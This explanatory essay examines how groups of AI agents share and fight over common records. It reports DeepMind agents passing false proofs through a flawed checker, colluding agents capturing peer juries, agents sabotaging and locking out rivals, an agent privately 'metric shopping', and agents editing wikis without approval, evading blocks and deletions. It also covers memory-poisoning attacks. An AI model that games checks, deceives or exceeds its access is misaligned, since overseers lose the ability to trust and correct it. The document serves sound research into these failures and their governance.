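In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a report on their experiment. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate and had not planned to study cheating.

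The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems, ranging from easy exercises to unproved conjectures. The problems were in Lean, a formal language that lets software check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, which, according to the technology site tbreak (2026), described them as peers at a scientific conference.

The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. When a submission passed an automatic checker, the system copied it to the library and closed the problem, so only the first agent with an accepted proof got credit. The instructions forbade cheating and threatened "zero credit" for any attempt to bypass the check, but only the checker enforced this.

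Clark gives the paper's timeline in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research. The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs through. Over the next 27 minutes, false proofs filled all 34 remaining places.

The agents had been solving a problem every 92 seconds on average. Now they were closing one every 48 seconds, even though the problems left were presumably the hardest, so anyone watching the run could have noticed that something was wrong.

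The method spread mainly through the library, and later also through private messages. Agents that went to the library to learn from good proofs found false ones that the system had accepted, worked out how they had passed, and wrote the method into their own notes. Readers learned from these entries how to produce more of them, whereas an ordinary false entry only misleads its readers about one fact.

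### Cheaters, converts and objectors

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

- Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule and used the flaw.
- Converts (5%) hesitated or refused at first, then started cheating.
- Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat and tried to stop the others.
- Unaware solvers (62%) kept working on real proofs and never noticed.

Of the 100 agents, 14 took 48% of the places. The same kinds of behavior appeared in independent runs.

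The agents that changed their minds had two main reasons. One was that the threatened punishment didn't happen. Prover-mu was afraid of losing credit until it saw other agents' false proofs accepted, and then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The other was that each problem closed after one accepted answer, so an honest proof of a hard theorem, which takes a long time, earned nothing if a false one was accepted first. Prover-nu tried to compete with honest proofs but gave up after other agents repeatedly took the problems it was working on.

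The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters. Prover-beta audited the library, told three other agents that its recent proofs were fake, and filed formal complaints. It then stopped proving theorems until someone restored the library's integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw on its own machine, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, reported the problem to the organizers, and quit. Prover-phi suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' behavior, but still demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers, and even some converts, proposed repairs to the checker.

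### Why the objections failed

The whistleblowers sent their complaints to a feedback channel they believed led to the organizers, but nobody read it during the run. The agents also had no procedure for disputing an entry and no way to remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. Prover-beta could tell other agents that a proof was fake, but the proof stayed in the library with the same mark of acceptance as a real one.

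Their warnings also had to reach agents that were busy with other work. Like the agents in the experiment on unprompted coordination through shared memory, the 62 unaware solvers may not have checked again for new entries, and they had less than half an hour to notice. Some protests may have helped the cheaters, because each agent that boycotted the task or quit left one fewer honest agent competing for the remaining problems.

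Still, the open channels let the whistleblowers discover the fraud by reading the library and warn each other through the board and private messages. According to The Next Web, the paper argues that cutting off communication would have removed this check without preventing the cheating.

However, agents don't always object to what a group is doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Earlier that year, other OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, which they used as a message board, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

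In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found no evidence so far that any agent on the July board tried to report the group or stop it. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In the DeepMind experiment, all 100 agents had access to the library from the start, including those that would refuse to cheat. If Anderson is right, a record that every agent can read is more likely to attract objections than one that only some agents know about.

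### Ostrom's principles

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They mean that enough agents knew and cared about the rule but had no power to enforce it. They base this diagnosis on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, or commons, such as fisheries and irrigation systems.

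In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described eight principles that long-lasting communities of this kind tend to follow. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that failing institutions tend to violate them. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) explains the first six in more detail. The table compares all eight with DeepMind's library.

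| Principle | DeepMind's library |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource and add to it | Met: 100 known agents could add files, and only through the checker |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Doubtful: the first accepted answer closed a problem, whether it was an exercise or an open conjecture |
| The people whom the rules affect set them | Not met: the researchers set the rules |
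| Monitoring of the resource and its users | Partly met: agents could inspect the library, but nobody read their reports |
| Graduated sanctions | Not met: agents could not penalize each other, and the threat of zero credit was empty |
| An accessible way to resolve conflicts | Not met: agents could not formally dispute an entry |
| Outside authorities respect the members' right to organize | Partly met: agents could organize a boycott but not change the rules |
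| Several layers of organization in a large system | Not met: all 100 agents belonged to one group |

The agents shared two resources, a pool of open problems and a library. The pool worked like a fishery, since a problem that one agent took was gone for everyone else. Reading the library didn't use it up, but each false entry made it less useful to every reader. The blood-pressure file is like the library in this respect, so it needs a way to correct or remove bad entries. A limit on how much each agent may take would help with the pool of problems but not with the file.

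*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to agents' shared memory. It argues that, besides controlling access, a group has to decide who may turn a candidate entry into a lasting one, what evidence that requires, and how to record disagreement. The paper presents its own design as a hypothesis and doesn't claim to prove that it works best.

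Principles from fishing villages may not carry over to software. People in a village usually have a reputation to protect and expect to meet again. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents' knowledge bases, points out that agents may remember nothing between sessions and face almost no social consequences for misbehaving. It suggests sanctions that escalate from warnings to limits on how fast an agent may write, then suspended privileges and finally a ban. But it argues that fear of punishment won't be enough and that software has to enforce the sanctions. The DeepMind case partly supports this. The threat of zero credit held prover-mu back at first, but it stopped working once the agent saw that nobody carried it out.

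Sanctions also give power to whoever decides on them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulated society of agents from three organizations. When one dishonest host controlled the record of offenses, it upheld all 55 false reports, and each led to a sanction against an innocent agent. When the organizations kept the record together, the same 55 reports all failed because an honest organization looked for the offense and found no entry. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* also warns that one punishment can set off others, and distinguishes sanctions from the arrangements that make them proportional and reversible. In the blood-pressure file, a dishonest or overconfident A could use sanctions to get rid of B.

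### Agents with the power to remove false proofs

A second Google DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, tested whether better institutions would have changed the outcome. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers again gave 100 agents 71 Lean conjectures, this time mostly using newer Gemini 4 models. They ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, some of which let agents review each other's work and impose sanctions through juries.

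Without these powers, between 44% and 50% of proofs were false, about the same as the 48% in the original run. With them, the agents retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent. They did so without specific instructions to monitor each other. This strongly supports the diagnosis, since the agents evidently used enforcement powers well when they had them.

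But when about half the agents colluded, they could take over a jury of peers and use it to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted better. All these juries were judging formal proofs, where a careful juror can establish whether a submission is genuine. Agents would find it much harder to judge what a drug trial shows.

### Would a sound checker have been enough?

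A simpler explanation of the original case is that the checker was faulty. If it had rejected prover-theta's first false proof, the other agents would have had nothing in the library to copy, and the whistleblowers nothing to protest.

Other theorem-proving systems lend some support to this view. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which several agents work on a theorem independently. The service publishes the first proof that passes an independent verifier and cancels the other attempts. Only the first answer wins here too, but an agent can't win on speed alone because its proof has to pass the verifier.

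*OPAL* (2026) tested how much enforcement matters when agents rewrite existing Lean proofs to make them more efficient. The experiment had 30 tasks under each of three conditions. A result is "fabricated" if the system accepted it but the full set of rules would have rejected it.

| Rules | Accepted | Fabricated | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 13 (48%) | 14 |
| Advice only | 27 | 2 (7%) | 25 |
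| Enforced | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the enforced rules are also the test for fabrication. The number of genuine results is more informative. It rose from 14 to 26 when software enforced the rules, so enforcement did not just discard work. Advice alone produced most of the improvement, whereas some agents in the DeepMind run disregarded an explicit instruction.

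Most failures in *OPAL* came from agents that wrongly believed they had succeeded. A checker is a better response to such mistakes than a sanction. Similarly, if A accidentally counts one drug trial twice, punishing A would do little good, but a program that compares trial registration numbers could catch the error.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied how cheating spreads among agents. The agents worked on programming tasks that included a faulty automatic test. They were instructed not to get around the test, but they could report it. When the shared record showed a single cheat by a teammate that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it broke the rule, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

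This result supports using a sound checker, because a cheat that never gets into the record can't have this effect. The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A good checker doesn't stop agents from trying to break the rule, though. In another of Vaid's experiments, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 59 of 172 agents still broke it when a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution. Those attempts use computing time, but they harm readers only if one gets through.

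Paglieri and colleagues reject the idea that fixing the checker would be enough. They argue that repairs lead to an endless contest in which cheaters have the advantage of speed and persistence. A simple calculation shows why a small weakness matters. If a checker catches 99% of false submissions and agents make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

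After that, other agents can copy the successful attempt from the library.

This argument seems too pessimistic for formal mathematics. Software can verify a Lean proof very strictly, and the DeepMind checker was a lightweight one. A stricter checker would probably have prevented what happened in this run. But someone would still have needed the right to delete false proofs already in the library, and the agents did not have it.

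The bigger problem is that most shared stores contain claims that no program can settle. Software could confirm that B's trial exists and had 400 patients, but not how much weight it deserves against the ones A found, or whether "the drug works" is a fair summary of them all. A checker would catch some errors in the blood-pressure file, but the agents would still need a way to handle the remaining disagreements.

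Warnings can limit rule-breaking, at least in some groups. Newsroom America reports that in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after the researchers planted one violation, and that warnings from law-abiding agents limited the spread. Those agents had several rounds to read the warnings, while in the DeepMind run the problems were gone in 27 minutes.

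### Three agents and one backend

Agents can also conflict when none of them has made a false claim. Anthropic tested this by telling three agents to rewrite the same program's backend, the part that runs on a server, from Python into another language, with a different language for each agent. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. A checker wouldn't have helped, because all three versions could have been correct.

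In each run, all three agents used the same Claude model and had up to four hours. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work and protected their own. They had no one to appeal to, whereas Wikipedia's editors can take a dispute to uninvolved editors.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the runs by how they ended:

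- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a solution.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realized the others were just following different instructions. They apologized, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in.

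These figures count only how runs ended, so they may overstate how well more capable models get along. Agents running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Most runs with the Mythos models and Opus 4.8 ended within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

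A temporary lockout can do lasting damage. An agent locked out for half an hour could have missed all of the false proofs in the DeepMind run. While a lockout lasted, one agent had captured the shared program. When a lockout ended in a truce, that agent presumably chose to give way, since the others no longer had the access to force it to.

All three agents in each run were equally capable, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one were much stronger. Equally capable agents each have some reason to fear retaliation. A much stronger agent would have less to fear, so whether it settled for a truce would depend mainly on its own restraint.

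Naming an arbiter in advance may avoid some of these conflicts. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way. But they did not rely on each other's work, so they had much less to fight over than the three agents with one backend.

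### Agreements that agents make for themselves

In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest they devised themselves. They tested which language made the program perform best, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent assigned to Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and still favor Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping".

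The same thing could happen in the blood-pressure file. If A and B agreed to settle their dispute by counting trials, A would have a good chance of winning, because it has read more of them. If they counted patients instead, B's 400-patient trial might outweigh several small ones. A capable agent would know which measure favored its side before proposing it, and the other agents might not.

The agents that lost the contest also gave up on what their users had asked for, and those users had no say in the agreement. With the blood-pressure file, the doctor could likewise receive an answer that all five agents accepted, without learning that they had disagreed or how they settled it.

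## How does Wikipedia stop the most persistent editor from winning?

Over more than two decades of arguing about shared pages, volunteers on the English Wikipedia have developed a series of steps for handling disputes. Most of these steps reduce what an editor can gain from speed, numbers, or persistence, and hardly any settle who is right.

Suppose the blood-pressure file were an article on the English Wikipedia, and A and B were human editors. B adds the negative trial of 400 patients. A thinks the trial was badly run and deletes it.

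### One dispute from the first revert to the last appeal

A's deletion is a revert, but neither editor has broken a rule yet. Wikipedia encourages people to change articles without asking first, and lets others undo those changes. The two editors should then discuss the change on the article's talk page, a public page for arguments about its content.

If they keep undoing each other's changes instead, they are in an edit war. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy as of May 2024, editors who repeatedly restore their preferred version are edit warring even if that version is correct. So B can't justify repeated reverts by showing that the trial is real. Editors may revert obvious vandalism as often as they like, but deleting something in good faith isn't vandalism.

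The talk page makes speed less important because the discussion has no deadline, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of persistence. Some editors give up on a dispute, especially if they don't know how to defend their edits under Wikipedia's complicated rules, and those who keep arguing decide what the page says.

The three-revert rule, which dates from 2004, removes most of the remaining advantage of speed. An editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, whether or not they concern the same material. Partial reverts count too. Several reverts in a row count as one if nobody else edits the page in between. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours usually still counts as edit warring.

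Under this rule, the dispute between A and B could go like this:

1. B adds the trial.
2. A deletes it and B restores it, three times over.
3. A has no reverts left, so the trial stays in the article until the next day.

In practice an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers such as blocking editors, might step in well before that. A's speed no longer helps, but an ally would, because A's side would then have six reverts to B's three. The rule limits reverts per person, so a second account would give A more only if nobody noticed that A was using both.

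The three-revert rule reportedly halved the number of reverts, but it didn't end long wars. The longest that researchers had found by 2020 took place in 2008, over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president. Twenty editors made 105 reverts, or about five each. A patient editor could also make three reverts a day for months. Administrators can therefore block people for edit warring even if they stay under the limit, and some contentious topics allow only one revert a day, or none. Wikipedia's software doesn't detect violations, so another editor has to report them.

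If A and B are still stuck, they can ask for outside help. A third opinion comes from one uninvolved editor and suits a dispute between two people. They can also open a request for comment, in which a bot invites uninvolved editors to discuss the question, with a 30-day deadline. Neither side then has to outlast the other, and the newcomers reduce the influence of any group of allies. English Wikipedia held more than 7,300 of these discussions in seven years. Many ended in an agreed result, but a significant number lapsed without one because experienced editors ignored them or they became too long and controversial for anyone to close. A separate noticeboard for dispute resolution did worse. Of its 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 237 ended in a resolution and 149 in failure, and volunteers closed the other 85% without a result.

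Inviting outsiders also gives each side a reason to recruit people who agree with it. Wikipedia calls this canvassing and forbids it. In 2026, editors indefinitely banned Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia cofounder, after concluding that he had called on his followers elsewhere to influence the site's content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Sanger called the ban further proof of the bias he had been criticizing.

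An administrator can also protect the page, so that only editors with certain privileges can change it. This immediately stops fast editors and crowds of new accounts, but it also freezes whichever version is there at the time. If A saved last, readers would see an article without B's trial until the protection ended.

Administrators can stop persistent edit warring more directly by blocking the editor. A first block usually lasts 24 hours, and repeated offenses bring longer ones. Administrators should use blocks to prevent disruption, not to punish, and should not normally use their powers in disputes they are involved in.

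Wikipedia's last resort for disputes between editors is the Arbitration Committee, which co-founder Jimmy Wales set up in 2003. It makes binding decisions about editors' conduct, but not about what articles should say. Critics argue that it favors people with better social skills.

Even after all these steps, editors who know the rules well may still have an advantage. Researchers who analyzed 5,414 editors' profiles found that the winners of edit wars were more likely to cite Wikipedia's policies, take part in arbitration and get their opponents banned. Above all, the winners controlled which sources an article cited. The researchers were surprised that policies meant to ensure balance had served one side. The winners may still have been right, since an editor with better sources would also cite the policy on sources more often.

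### Measuring edit wars

Most articles never go through this. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) notes that most have a single author or a few authors who wrote separate parts without much interaction. The paper identifies the exceptions using a measure of controversy based on reverts. Software compares all versions of an article, and when two are identical, it counts the edit that produced the later one as a revert.

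Many reverts only remove vandalism or correct a mistake, so the measure counts mutual reverts, where each of two editors has reverted the other at least once. Each pair gets a weight equal to the number of edits by its less active member, because a fight between two experienced editors is usually more serious than one between a veteran and a beginner. The controversy score is

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

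where E is the number of editors who have worked on the article, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits by the two members of a pair, and the sum runs over all pairs with mutual reverts.

Suppose an article has 20 editors, and two of them, A with 60 edits and B with 10, have reverted each other. M is then 20 × 10 = 200. It would be only 20 if B had made a single edit, and 1,000 if B had made 50.

Up to March 2010, the articles on George W. Bush, anarchism and Muhammad had the highest scores on the English Wikipedia. Half of the top ten articles on the Spanish edition were about football clubs.

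Iñiguez and colleagues also followed M over time. In most controversial articles, a single war broke out and then settled, as with the article on the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad. Others, such as "Iran", went through cycles of war and peace as new events came up. A never-ending war, such as the one over "Barack Obama", needed a subject that people strongly disputed in the real world and that was constantly in the news.

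The measure can miss capture. If A deletes B's trial and B gives up, there is no mutual revert, so the pair adds nothing to M. An article whose owner has driven everyone else away can therefore look peaceful. The measure also misses partial reverts, which don't restore an identical version. An operator who used it to monitor agents would find fights but could miss cases where one agent had already won.

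### Why newcomers can keep a war going

Iñiguez and colleagues also built a model to explain why some wars end and others don't. Each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the article has a position A on the same scale. For the drug, 0 could stand for "it doesn't work" and 1 for "it works". At each update the model picks editors at random and applies these rules:

- Talk: if two editors' opinions differ by less than a tolerance εₜ, the editors move closer together. Otherwise they ignore each other.
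- Edit: if an editor is further from the article than a tolerance ε, so that |x − A| > ε, the editor changes the article: A → A + μ(x − A).
- Accept: if |x − A| < ε, the editor leaves the article alone and moves towards it: x → x + μ(A − x).

Here μ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each change goes.

Suppose ε is 0.6 and μ is 0.5, the article is at 0.67, and two editors hold the extreme opinions 0 and 1. They are too far apart to influence each other by talking. The editor at 0 is 0.67 away from the article, which is more than 0.6, so that editor moves it halfway toward 0, to 0.33. The editor at 1 is then 0.67 away and moves it back to 0.67. The article keeps moving between these two positions for as long as the editors take turns.

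The war ends once one editor looks at the page twice in a row. After moving the article to 0.33, the editor at 0 reads it again, finds it acceptable and shifts their own position to 0.17. The other editor then moves the article back to 0.67, but this is only 0.5 away from the first editor, who leaves it alone. Iñiguez and colleagues show that a war in a fixed group always ends, although it can take an extremely long time in a large one.

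Newcomers change this. If the editor who has shifted to 0.17 leaves and a new one arrives at 0, the newcomer is 0.67 away from the article and the war starts again. With changing membership, the model guarantees lasting peace only if

ε > 1 / (2 − μ)

which is 0.67 in this example. Below that level, the outcome depends on whether a war ends before new extremists arrive. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.42 and a replacement probability of 0.001 per update, the group was mostly at peace, with short conflicts. At 0.003, the conflicts became persistent and the peaceful periods tended to disappear.

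A newcomer with an extreme opinion causes little trouble alone, because a few edits bring the article close enough to their view. Long edit wars need dissatisfied editors on both sides. Blocking an editor who has started to compromise could prolong a war if a less moderate editor replaces them.

In the model, groups can also reach agreement without the majority persuading everyone else. For intermediate values of μ, fixed groups swung back and forth and then settled quickly, often near one of the extremes rather than where the largest group had started.

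The model places opinions on a single scale, which real disagreements rarely fit, and it leaves out administrators, sources and whether a claim is true. It also gives everyone the same chance to act, so no editor is unusually persistent, yet an edit war can still go on forever. The three-revert rule limits each editor, but a steady supply of editors can replace one another. The model matches Wikipedia only qualitatively, because nobody can observe editors' opinions directly.

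### When the administrators are the problem

Protection and blocks work only if administrators use them fairly. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators who had taken control of the edition used these tools against people who objected, so those people had nobody inside the edition to appeal to.

Editors from other Wikimedia projects helped end the capture by documenting the abuses in public discussions. In late 2020, a ban from every Wikimedia project removed one of the leading administrators, and Croatian editors could then remove others. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared the Croatian edition with its Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian counterparts, which faced similar threats but largely escaped capture. They attribute the difference to a combination of features: the Croatian edition was a valuable target, was less open in its early years about who could gain authority, and relied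 on personal ties more than formal rules.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has also intervened directly. In 2021, it permanently banned seven users of the Chinese Wikipedia and removed the administrator rights of 12 others, as Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported. The Foundation found that some people had deliberately won their communities' trust to gain access and advance an agenda. This is hard to prevent because honest editors also earn those rights through good conduct. An authority above the community can end a capture, but only if it notices, which took about nine years in the Croatian case. That authority could also become a source of capture itself.

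A small group can gain control of a wiki without planning to. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill examined 683 wikis and found that control tended to become more oligarchic as the number of contributors grew. Something similar seems to have happened in the English Wikipedia's discussions about deleting articles. More than 160,000 people have taken part, but 1,218 of them, less than 1%, wrote over half of the comments, and the share written by veterans has grown. The first comment in a discussion also helps predict its outcome, probably in part because later participants follow it.

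This concentration isn't necessarily harmful. Veterans presumably know the rules better, and someone has to do the work.

### Rules for bots

Wikipedia had rules for automated editors long before language models could write articles. The May 2024 version of its bot policy gives three reasons for them: bots can edit much faster than people, people check each bot edit less closely, and bots can do serious damage if they malfunction.

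Before a bot starts work, its operator must apply for approval and describe exactly what it will do. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, typically allows a short trial and checks the edits before deciding. Approval covers only the task in the application. The bot needs its own account, usually with a name ending in "Bot", and its page must identify the operator, who is responsible for repairing any damage. Administrators can immediately block a bot that runs without approval.

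Wikipedia bots are usually limited to 20 edits a minute, and for all but the most urgent tasks they should run slowly enough for people to review their edits. They also should not make unsupervised changes that depend on context. This rule covers even spelling corrections, because a program can't reliably tell an error from a quotation. A language model may be much better at this, but most of an agent's work in a shared store, such as deciding how to summarize a trial, would still need supervision under the rule.

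Approved bots can undo each other's work too. In 2017, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that bots on the English Wikipedia had reverted one another much more often than human editors had, sometimes in exchanges that continued for years. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined these edits and concluded that the great majority were routine maintenance. For example, if an editor renames a page, a bot updates the links to it, and if the page is renamed again, another bot updates them again. The second update looks like a revert in the data, but the bots don't disagree. Someone counting reverts among AI agents could also mistake routine updates for conflict, and would have to read the entries to tell them apart.

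### Agents that didn't ask

Approval works for operators who apply for it. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting. The account was run by an AI agent that used Claude and OpenClaw, software that let it act by itself. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent lists "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" as articles it had written.

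The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that on March 6, volunteers who review new articles flagged the agent's work as machine-written. The agent confirmed that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page, but Wikipedia's rules prohibit using AI to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, after which the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

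Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what it was for. The agent replied at length and named a person as its operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it didn't work, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then wrote a complaint against an editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked others to file it. Editors blocked the agent from its talk page too, and it continued complaining on a blog and on Moltbook.

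Gizmodo notes that the operator told 404 Media he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, so he may have been responsible for some of the agent's persistence. Either way, a few volunteers had to spend days on an account they had identified almost immediately. Skill in arguing from Wikipedia's policies seems to help human editors win disputes, and the agent could do this without years of practice.

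TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a person. According to The Wikipedian, some editors thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered such agents, while others pointed out that an agent can cause trouble without high speed or volume. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, services that make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Volunteers caught both accounts quickly, but that is little evidence of how many others they have missed.

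The Wikimedia Foundation also investigated agents that it believes OpenAI operated, and published the results on October 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without seeking approval, but almost all of the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks these may have been attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites.

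Agents also tried and failed to break into a public note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. Other agents took notes there about their tasks, but the Foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. Agents sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. OpenAI did not respond when Greig (2026) asked for comment for *Wikimedia Foundation*, his report for the news site The Record.

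These findings don't show that agents have distorted Wikipedia's articles. The bot policy allows a small number of test edits in sandboxes without approval, although changing a citation tool goes well beyond that. The Foundation was concerned about the effort needed to investigate the activity and attribute it to anyone. This should worry the operators of other shared records, because the volunteers who run a small wiki have far fewer resources. On the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, deleting pages wasn't enough to stop them. Fortune (2026) reports that after moderators started deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others that involved a backup page.

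### Safeguards that depend on human limits

Many of Wikipedia's safeguards work partly because editors are people. The table shows what each one takes for granted.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about people | How agents can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Three reverts per person per day | Running many convincing accounts is hard work | One operator can run hundreds of agents, each with its own account |
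| Talk pages | Arguing takes effort, so people save it for what matters to them | An agent can answer every message at length within a minute |
| Volunteers who check new edits | Writing a plausible edit usually takes longer than checking it | An agent can write much faster than a person can check |
| Blocks | Losing an account means losing a reputation built over years | A new agent with a new account may cost almost nothing |
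| Waiting for tempers to cool | People get tired, lose interest or change their minds | An agent can restart from the same instructions with the same aim |

The time it takes to check edits may be the most serious of these problems. If an agent needs 20 seconds to write a plausible edit and a volunteer needs five minutes to check its sources, one agent can keep 15 volunteers busy. An agent working at the usual maximum for an approved bot, 20 edits a minute, would occupy 100. Bots already remove obvious vandalism faster than any person could, and agents could presumably help to check sources. But they might make the same errors as the agent that wrote the edit, especially if both run on the same model.

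In Iñiguez and colleagues' model, edit wars end because editors who read an acceptable version move towards it. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can't do this. Each time it restarts with an instruction such as "make sure the article says the drug works", it resembles a newcomer with an extreme opinion. Two such agents with opposite instructions could keep a war going forever, even if each was reasonable within a single session. Giving them a record of earlier discussions and the freedom to compromise should help, as it did when Anthropic's agents discovered why they were in conflict and agreed on a truce.

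Other safeguards work well for agents too. A full version history makes an agent's edit as easy to undo as a person's. Any kind of editor can have a named operator who must repair the damage it does, if that operator can be found. The rule that administrators stay out of their own disputes applies equally to an agent that approves entries.

Some rules should work better among agents than among people. Wikipedia relies on its editors to notice and report a fourth revert, but the software behind a shared store can reject it automatically. A company that runs a private store can also give each agent one account and refuse everyone else, which an open encyclopedia can't do. An agent then can't get around the limit by creating extra accounts.

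But it doesn't make the editors independent. If C has read only A's entries on the drug, C may delete B's trial in good faith after A has used up its three reverts. Neither A nor C has broken a rule or created a false account, but A's side has six reverts and B still has three.

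## Who should be allowed to write, change and delete?

A limit on reverts only slows down agents trying to delete B's trial. The software behind a shared store can block the deletion entirely if the people who run the store decide in advance who may read, add, overwrite, delete and promote entries.

### Biba's integrity model

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation worked out rules of this kind for American military computers. He wanted to prevent sabotage of, for example, a database of transport routes that many people could consult but military planners would depend on in an emergency.

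His model gives every entry o an integrity level i(o) and every agent s a level i(s). The higher the level, the more others can rely on that entry or agent. The strict version has two main rules:

- Agent s may change entry o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).
- Agent s may read entry o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).

Each agent can read only entries at or above its own trust level and write only entries at or below it. The writing rule stops low-trust agents from altering high-trust entries. The reading rule stops an honest high-trust agent from copying a false claim from a low-trust entry into a high-trust one. Together, the rules prevent a claim from rising above the trust level where it started, however many agents pass it on.

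Suppose the blood-pressure file has three levels, with web pages at 0, the five agents and their notes at 1, and a summary for the doctor at 2. An attacker who takes control of C can't change the summary. A false trial report on the web can't get into the file either, because no agent may read it. But the same rule would have kept out the trial B found, which also came from an outside report. Applied strictly, the model keeps out errors from outside, but it also leaves the file nearly empty.

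Biba also described more lenient versions. Under his low-water-mark policy, an agent may read anything but falls to the level of the least trusted entry it has read:

i(s) after reading = min(i(s), i(o))

B could then read the trial report, but doing so would drop B to level 0, where it could no longer write to the file. Biba recognized that a program could lock itself out of its own work this way, and that only a restart would help.

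Under his ring policy, levels are fixed, and an agent may read anything and write at or below its own level. B could add its trial, but an agent that had believed a false report could add that report too. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this version relies on programs processing their inputs correctly. Language models often fail to do this. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues described earlier, the models repeated almost every false entry that had no true entry beside it.

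### Limiting what an entry can be used for

*ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design for agents, applies the low-water mark to entries. A new entry gets the lowest authority of anything the agent used to write it, and only the owner can raise that authority. How much this rule interferes with ordinary requests depends on what the store does with low-authority entries. Li, Kang and colleagues measured this in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), using a set of memory-poisoning attacks mixed with ordinary requests. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-terra. The last column is the share of explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later answered correctly.

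| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Requests remembered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
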